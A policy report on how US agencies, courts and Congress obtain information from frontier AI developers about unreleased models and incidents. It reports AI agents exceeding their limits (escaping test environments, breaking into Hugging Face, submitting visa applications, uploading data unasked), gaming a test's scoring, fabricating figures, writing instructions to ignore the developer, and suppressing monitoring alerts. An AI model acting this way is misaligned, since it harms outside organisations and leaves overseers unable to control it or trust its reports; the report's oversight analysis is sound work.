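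Models under review stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios adds that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. But the executive order mentions insider risk only in connection with the government's access, so the limit may well apply to government employees instead.

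In practice, the framework may apply to very few companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. A developer and the White House could also disagree about whether a model is state of the art.

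Smaller labs complain that they cannot read rules that may affect their business. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that officials did not brief has to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But the exemption spares developers of open models a review that could delay their releases.

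*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework's publication. A White House official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, but it doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules on confidentiality.

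### What a tester sees and misses

Suppose a developer gives the government a nearly finished model on June 1 and plans to release it to trusted partners on July 1. With the safeguards off, testers can have the model search for flaws in widely used software or attack a simulated company network. They can compare its results with those of older models, tell the developer about weaknesses and start warning utilities. By the end of the month they would probably have a good idea of how dangerous the model could be if misused.

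They would know much less about what the model had already done. The developer's staff might have been using it since April to write training code, giving it broad access to the company's systems and reviewing little of its work. The testers' copy would contain no record of this. Testers also could not tell from it how large the training run was, how well the developer protects the weights, or whether earlier versions behaved badly before further training corrected them.

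A model that the developer keeps for its own use might never reach the testers, because the order ties the period of government access to a planned release and such a model has no release date. A company could still volunteer it, and CAISI's work on unreleased models shows that developers sometimes share models early. But the officials who asked for nearly finished versions in August were steering companies away from early sharing.

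Two OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to events inside the company in early May 2026, according to Nolan's account of their talk. Agents being used to evaluate an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. Officials testing a copy of the model elsewhere would not have seen those notes.

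Testing has its own risks. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Government testers who ask for models without safeguards therefore need very secure places to run them.

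### Legal protection for shared information

A developer may worry that information it volunteers will be used in a lawsuit or by a regulator, or reported in the press. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses some of these concerns for companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the act protects companies from liability for sharing the information and from some antitrust claims, exempts the information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. Sharing also does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice.

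The act covers only "cyber threat indicators", such as a software vulnerability or the traces of an attack, and "defensive measures" against them. Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* explains that information about AI has to fit one of these categories. If a model discovers a flaw in a web browser, the developer can report it under the act, and can probably also report how hackers tried to steal the model's weights. But the date of the next training run is not a threat indicator, nor is the fact that an internal model now does much of the company's research.

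The June order also created the "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse for information about software flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that the clearinghouse collects vulnerabilities found by advanced models and coordinates the repairs, and that the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the Defense Department manage it. A sudden run of serious discoveries from one developer would give officials an indirect hint that it had a stronger model.

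The 2015 act has been almost as unstable as the Defense Production Act. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods and let it lapse twice. The latest stopgap funding law moved its end date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). That was still the date in late November (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). If the act lapses again, information companies have already shared stays protected, but their lawyers may advise them to share less.

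The House version of the annual defence bill, but not the Senate version, would renew the act for ten years. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on the cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The administration wants a renewal without such conditions, and 35 business groups asked Congress in a letter for a ten-year renewal, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

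Analysts disagree about how much a lapse would matter. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the act never led to more sharing and that its main programme, which exchanges threat data automatically, had clearly failed by 2022. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, thinks AI has made such sharing more urgent. It cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model to perform 80 to 90 percent of the work. The disclosure shows that an AI developer can have evidence of an attack that no government agency has noticed.

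Other laws protect secrets unrelated to cyber threats, and these laws don't expire. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release. A company can't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing the company's documents.

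### The case for and against voluntary access

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The administration completed its framework in 60 days, while BIS had not finished its reporting rule more than four months after proposing it. Officials and companies can also update the terms as models change, without rewriting a regulation or waiting for Congress.

Supporters can also argue that cooperation produces better information. A developer that expects to be fined for what it admits has reason to answer only what a regulator asks, whereas one that trusts the testers may give them a model without safeguards and explain how to get the best performance from it. The developer also gets help from government experts in weapons and foreign hacking. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a company is being candid, because it chooses what to share.

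The main objection to voluntary testing is that developers can choose whether to take part. A developer with an alarming model has the most to lose from showing it to officials, and can delay, submit a weaker version or decline. The arrangement therefore works best with companies that would have been fairly open anyway.

Others doubt that the review is really voluntary. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up after release. The export controls the government placed on Anthropic's models in June probably added to that impression. OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and considers it more arbitrary than Biden's approach. A company under such pressure has no formal decision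 to challenge in court, and by its terms the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, also objects to the secrecy, because the public cannot judge rules that only the companies have read. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, would move the reviews from the national security agencies to a civilian agency, where Congress and the public could question them more easily. That might make the reviews more accountable, though the NSA would probably still have to supply much of the hacking expertise.

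## The September 2026 accord and how much companies have disclosed voluntarily

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor their models and have outsiders check the monitoring, but they did not promise to tell the government what they found.

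### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had joined the 2023 White House commitments, but neither signed the accord.

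The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
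- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover a model well before its release. But the reports go to the company's own board. In the 2023 commitments, companies had at least promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments.

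The accord sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments, and no official is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

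Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A developer could, for instance, ask its auditor to examine the controls on its released models and leave out a stronger model that only its staff use. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the accord doesn't settle who is qualified to do the audits.

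The accord could still help officials indirectly. A company that complies with it will have audit reports and board papers about its unreleased models, and an agency with subpoena power could demand them. Without such records, investigators would have to reconstruct events from staff interviews and computer logs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

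The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on February 12, 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability".

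Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system for AI labs. It should warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a separate working group on the accord.

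If it works, the reporting system would fill a gap in the testing agreements, which give officials a model but no history of what it has done. Officials might still not learn about training plans or ordinary internal use. It is unclear what would oblige a company to report. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and a task force cannot create a legal duty by adopting a charter, so the administration would have to rely on goodwill or on an existing power such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

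In the week of that meeting, the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. But they did not set a deadline for notification, so a developer and an official whose network its model had entered might disagree about whether three weeks spent establishing what the model did was prompt.

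By December 5, the task force was 51 days into its 120 days. Its visible output seems to be the charter, the commissioned report and the warning, with the reporting system still to come.

### How companies scored on earlier promises

In the 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight voluntary commitments of 2023. They included the 15 companies that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They gave credit only for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed.

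The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did especially badly on their promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the public had no evidence the company was keeping this promise. The company may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, and some may have described theirs to officials in private.

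The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers publish, is broader. Its 2025 edition scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including some on training data, computing power, model testing and use after release. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Part of the fall may be because the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time. Still, developers were particularly secretive about training data and training compute, and the 2023 executive order used training compute to decide who had to report. The large frontier developers mostly scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

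Both studies measure published information, so neither can show how much the companies told the government in confidence. They also give companies credit for describing their procedures, but officials may care more about whether a company reports a particular failure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models gained access to the internet, exploited software flaws and reached a limited amount of private data. It called the incident the most severe of its kind to date.

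In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. METR cannot compel a company to open its records, so such an investigation depends on the company's cooperation.

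Earlier warning signs included the notes that the agents had been leaving one another since early May. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some people at OpenAI had useful information well before July, though they could hardly have predicted this particular attack.

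Axios was covering the break-in by July 23, so the public learned of it within weeks at most. Less serious events took much longer to emerge. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models had uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. OpenAI also found 27 working summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore messages from its developer.

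OpenAI announced a new disclosure procedure on the same day. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. The company promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. The Hugging Face break-in would presumably have been one of these, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders may have no fixed deadline. But OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. The timetable covers disclosure to the public, not to the government.

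### The visa applications

The task force's first case concerned Anthropic. Stan reports that one of the company's test models had submitted visa applications. The developer has the logs that link such applications to the model. Visa officers could in principle have noticed something odd without Anthropic's help, but they would have had little reason to suspect an AI model in a company's test environment.

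The task force warned about delayed notification in the same week that its interest in the case became public. Its leaders addressed the warning to every AI company, so it is hard to tell how far Anthropic's conduct prompted it. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had by then also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

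### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

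Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, so the agency had probably already heard about the discovery. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the findings were new and valid. Officials received a warning about the abilities of unreleased models and had time to act before the news became public, which is close to what supporters of government visibility hope for.

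The circumstances made disclosure unusually easy. Neither company had done anything wrong, since the weaknesses were in other people's algorithms. Security researchers customarily tell those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, and the NSA was an obvious recipient. Because the companies announced jointly, neither gave a rival an advantage by speaking first. They also had a selfish reason to act, since their own systems use cryptography.

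Even so, the statement was about the discovery, not the models that made it. Officials could infer from it that both companies had unreleased models with exceptional mathematical ability, but not how the companies were using those models or how well they could control them.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When the government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
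| OpenAI models upload files to public sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | September 16, 2026 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | By July 23, 2026 |
| An Anthropic test model submits visa applications | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-October 2026 | By October 16, 2026 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models find cryptographic weaknesses | Unclear | Unclear | Before the public, probably by December 2, 2026 | December 5, 2026 |

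To judge whether a company delayed, an outsider needs to know when its staff discovered the problem and when they told officials. The discovery date is unclear in all four cases. Without it, an outsider may not be able to tell from an announcement whether the company found the problem the day before or two months earlier.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they often know about a problem before their company decides what to disclose. OpenAI's September procedure lets staff who think an incident should be public appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues disagree, but the appeal stays inside the company.

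On October 9, about three weeks after announcing that procedure, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The Associated Press reported that the three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

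Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules they agreed to. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make an evaluation more accurate. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. This matters for the accord because outside auditors need frank answers from a developer's staff.

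Some employees talk to journalists instead. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed sources to report the scale of the problems that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Officials can read such stories, but a leak gives them no documents to check, and the source decides when to talk and what to leave out.

### Why companies disclose or stay silent

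A reporting duty alone would not produce reports of incidents that a company hasn't detected. OpenAI told Axios that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch some of its incidents, and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company's review of past behaviour had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The accord's promise of better internal monitoring could help if companies keep it.

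Even when a company knows about a failure, it has legal reasons to be cautious about disclosing it, because a detailed public account can help a plaintiff prove a case. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its models, including the Hugging Face break-in, according to Linford's *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (2026). Under OpenAI's procedure, legal obligations may delay the publication of details. Also in November, a White House panel recommended a year of liability relief for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity problems in good faith, according to Linford's *Google cuts patch secrecy as AI outpaces old fix deadlines* (2026). Such relief would probably encourage reports, but depending on its terms, it could also make it harder for victims to recover their losses.

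Concern for its reputation can make a company more or less willing to disclose an incident. A company that admits to a rogue model may frighten customers and investors, but it will probably look worse if a victim or a journalist reveals the incident first. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and speak, so OpenAI could not expect to keep the break-in secret for long. OpenAI had much more control over whether the public learned that a model had hidden mistakes during training.

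Competition also discourages disclosure, because a developer that reports every problem can look less safe than a rival that reports none. Disclosure may do less damage to a company's reputation once several others have reported problems too. By early August, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported incidents in which models exploited or entered systems they should not have. Mills reports that the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents led top AI executives to call for a slowdown and stronger regulation. A legal duty that applied to all developers would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing first.

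Companies and officials do not agree on what counts as an incident. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. As a result, the counts vary widely. OpenAI disclosed six incidents on September 16, while California's lawsuit concerns 80. On September 26, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

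The largest figure includes failed attempts to get round safeguards and tests in which researchers deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real harm. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model tasks that it could not solve without escaping from a secure environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Requiring a separate report on each one would overwhelm officials with paperwork. But a rule limited to proven harm would not have covered the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another in May.

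## Information powers of the FTC, the SEC, Congress and the courts

Several public bodies can demand information from almost any American business, including AI developers that would rather not share it, under laws that predate frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has used such powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, and California has used them on OpenAI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their risks, and committees of Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses. Unlike those under the Defense Production Act, these powers have no expiry date.

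### Section 6(b) orders

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. The FTC can do this without suspecting that anyone has broken the law. It sets the deadline and can require answers under oath. FTC staff may publish a report on the findings, but the law generally bars them from revealing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The fine for ignoring an order is only a few hundred dollars a day, so a court order to comply is the stronger threat.

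On January 25, 2024, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The FTC asked about the terms of the deals, the reasons for them, their influence on decisions such as product releases, and competition for chips and other inputs. The companies had 45 days to answer.

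FTC staff published their report on January 17, 2025, almost a year after the orders went out. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of the developers' revenue and some consultation and control rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services. The cloud companies could also get sensitive technical information that other companies could not. The inquiry was about competition, so the report contained little on what the models could do.

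The second inquiry began on September 11, 2025, and concerned companion chatbots. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they approved the chatbots' characters, how they made money from users' attention, and what they did with personal information from conversations. Almost 15 months later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report.

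The FTC could ask about hacking tests much as it asked about tests for harm to children. It could do so fairly quickly because there are so few frontier developers. Federal agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions, and both inquiries stayed below that number.

### Civil investigative demands

When the FTC suspects a violation, it can use a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply to it. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and the responses can lead to a lawsuit. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

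The FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to Axios, each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question top executives under oath and to send demands to other AI organisations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms the subpoenas and reports that the investigation began that summer. *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that a senior FTC official described the investigation to Reuters as the first formal American enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control.

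An FTC investigation has to concern unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that falsely told customers it tested its models in secure isolation may have deceived them. The FTC could also call careless testing unfair if it was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not avoid. The FTC would find it harder to justify a demand for information about a dangerous model that a developer had kept secure and had not misled anyone about.

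### What a company discloses when it goes public

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC describing its business, finances, management, main contracts, lawsuits and risks. Investors can sue over a material false statement or omission, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably have considered important.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. Anthropic (2026) released the public version on October 26 and said it planned to list its shares on Nasdaq. SEC staff therefore had the document for nearly five months before the public saw it. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, explains that a company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

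The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several warnings about internal use. Anthropic said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine this work or operate outside its controls. It also said that models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure their alignment.

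An amendment on November 2 added a more specific warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An official who read this would learn that Anthropic expected its models to greatly speed up AI development, but not which model was responsible or how closely staff supervised it. The financial disclosures were far more exact, listing $5.0 billion of short-term computing purchases in the third quarter and future commitments of about $895.4 billion.

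Materiality is a poor measure of public danger because it depends on what matters to investors. Suppose an Anthropic model broke into a hospital's network and the company paid $50 million in compensation. Because that is only about 0.3% of its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, its lawyers might conclude that investors did not need to know, unless the scandal was likely to drive away customers. The loss of a large contract could easily be material, even if it posed no danger to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the costs its products impose on everyone else.

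General warnings about what could happen also leave readers unsure what has already happened. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. But the SEC does not test models, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" to look like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

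Once its shares are trading, a company must file quarterly and annual reports. It must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, unless the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. But the rule covers only incidents that put the company's own systems or data at risk. If a model attacked another company's network and left its developer's systems unharmed, the developer might not have to report the attack under this rule.

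### Congress

Congress can investigate any subject on which it could pass a law. Committees usually begin with a letter, which a company can legally ignore. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about censorship in AI models. He had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier over its contacts with that administration about content moderation.

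In November 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Dario Amodei to testify about the Chinese espionage campaign that had used Anthropic's model. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, to a hearing three weeks later. No committee appears to have subpoenaed a frontier developer about the abilities of an unreleased model.

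Many House committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the minority party's agreement, while members of the minority mostly have to rely on letters. Someone who defies a subpoena can be imprisoned for up to a year for contempt of Congress, but the full House or Senate must first vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department must then decide to prosecute. An administration could protect a company executive it favoured by declining to prosecute.

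Contempt proceedings are also slow. A House committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, in September 2021. He entered prison in July 2024, about 18 months after the committee ceased to exist. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Congressional committees can hear sensitive evidence in private, but they can also publish it, even if it contains trade secrets. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they do in committee.

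### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can investigate companies under state law. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued the company on November 16.

The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding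 weeks that agents had escaped.

According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If so, a duty to report known incidents would not have warned officials while the attack was under way. The complaint also describes attacks on foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

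In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the attorney general's office.

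During the investigation, OpenAI had already told the state about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

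The lawsuit gives the state another way to get them. In discovery, the stage in which each side collects evidence, the state can demand documents and written answers and question OpenAI's staff under oath. It could ask for test logs, the agents' messages to one another, internal warnings and the records behind each of the 80 incidents. California law normally gives a company 30 days to respond to a document request, but OpenAI can object, and a judge may then need months to decide what the company must hand over.

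Much of this evidence may stay secret. Judges often let companies mark documents confidential so that only the parties, their lawyers and their experts can read them. Evidence used at trial is usually public, but a settlement could keep much of it from being disclosed. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an earlier investigation, into OpenAI's corporate restructuring, that lasted a year and a half and ended in concessions instead of a trial.

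Private lawsuits can also reveal internal company matters. In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's case against the company about merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023. His account became public about two years after the talks.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for each violation of the competition law. The penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, but it could be far larger if the court counted every person whom a false statement reached.

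A group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's also asked OpenAI for information about the break-in. At least eight states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. Those lawsuits could produce evidence about its released products, but probably less about its internal models.

### Asking about an unreleased model

Officials could use most of these powers to find out whether a developer has an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks, but the conditions differ greatly from one power to another.

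| Power | Could it produce an answer? | Likely time | Who could see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) order | Yes, as a question about the company's business and practices | About two months if the company cooperates | FTC staff; the public sees at most a general report |
| Civil investigative demand | Yes, if the question bears on a possible unfair or deceptive practice | Weeks to months | FTC staff; perhaps the public, if the FTC sues |
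| Securities filing | Probably only as a general warning | Months before a listing, then at regular intervals | Everyone, including foreign spies |
| Congressional demand | Yes | Weeks if the company cooperates; possibly years if it refuses | The committee, and anyone else if the committee publishes it |
| California's lawsuit | Perhaps, if the judge considers the model relevant | Months | The parties, and perhaps the public at trial |

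California's case concerns past incidents, so OpenAI could argue that a newer model is irrelevant. The state could reply that it wants an order covering future testing, and that its complaint mentions the more advanced models OpenAI is developing.

The wording of the question would also matter, because a company could honestly answer no if it had never run a suitable test or did not consider a simulated network well defended. Officials would do better to ask for all results of hacking tests since a certain date.

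Even a full answer might not reach the people who could use it. The FTC can legally share confidential answers with other law enforcement agencies, but it is not clear that these include the NSA's cybersecurity staff or the Commerce Department's model testers. A judge's confidentiality order could also prevent California from warning a power company.

### Objections to relying on these powers

The usual complaint is that investigations come too late. The FTC issued its demands about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued a month after that. In that time a developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it. The FTC can issue Section 6(b) orders and Congress can ask questions before an accident happens, but officials have to know what to ask.

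The work is also scattered among bodies that employ mainly lawyers, accountants and economists. The FTC has some technologists, but few investigators at these bodies could judge whether a hacking test was well designed. Investigators in separate cases may request the same documents, while no investigation covers every developer. Fear of lawsuits can also make companies less candid. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic says in its filing that opponents could use its openness about the dangers of AI against it in court.

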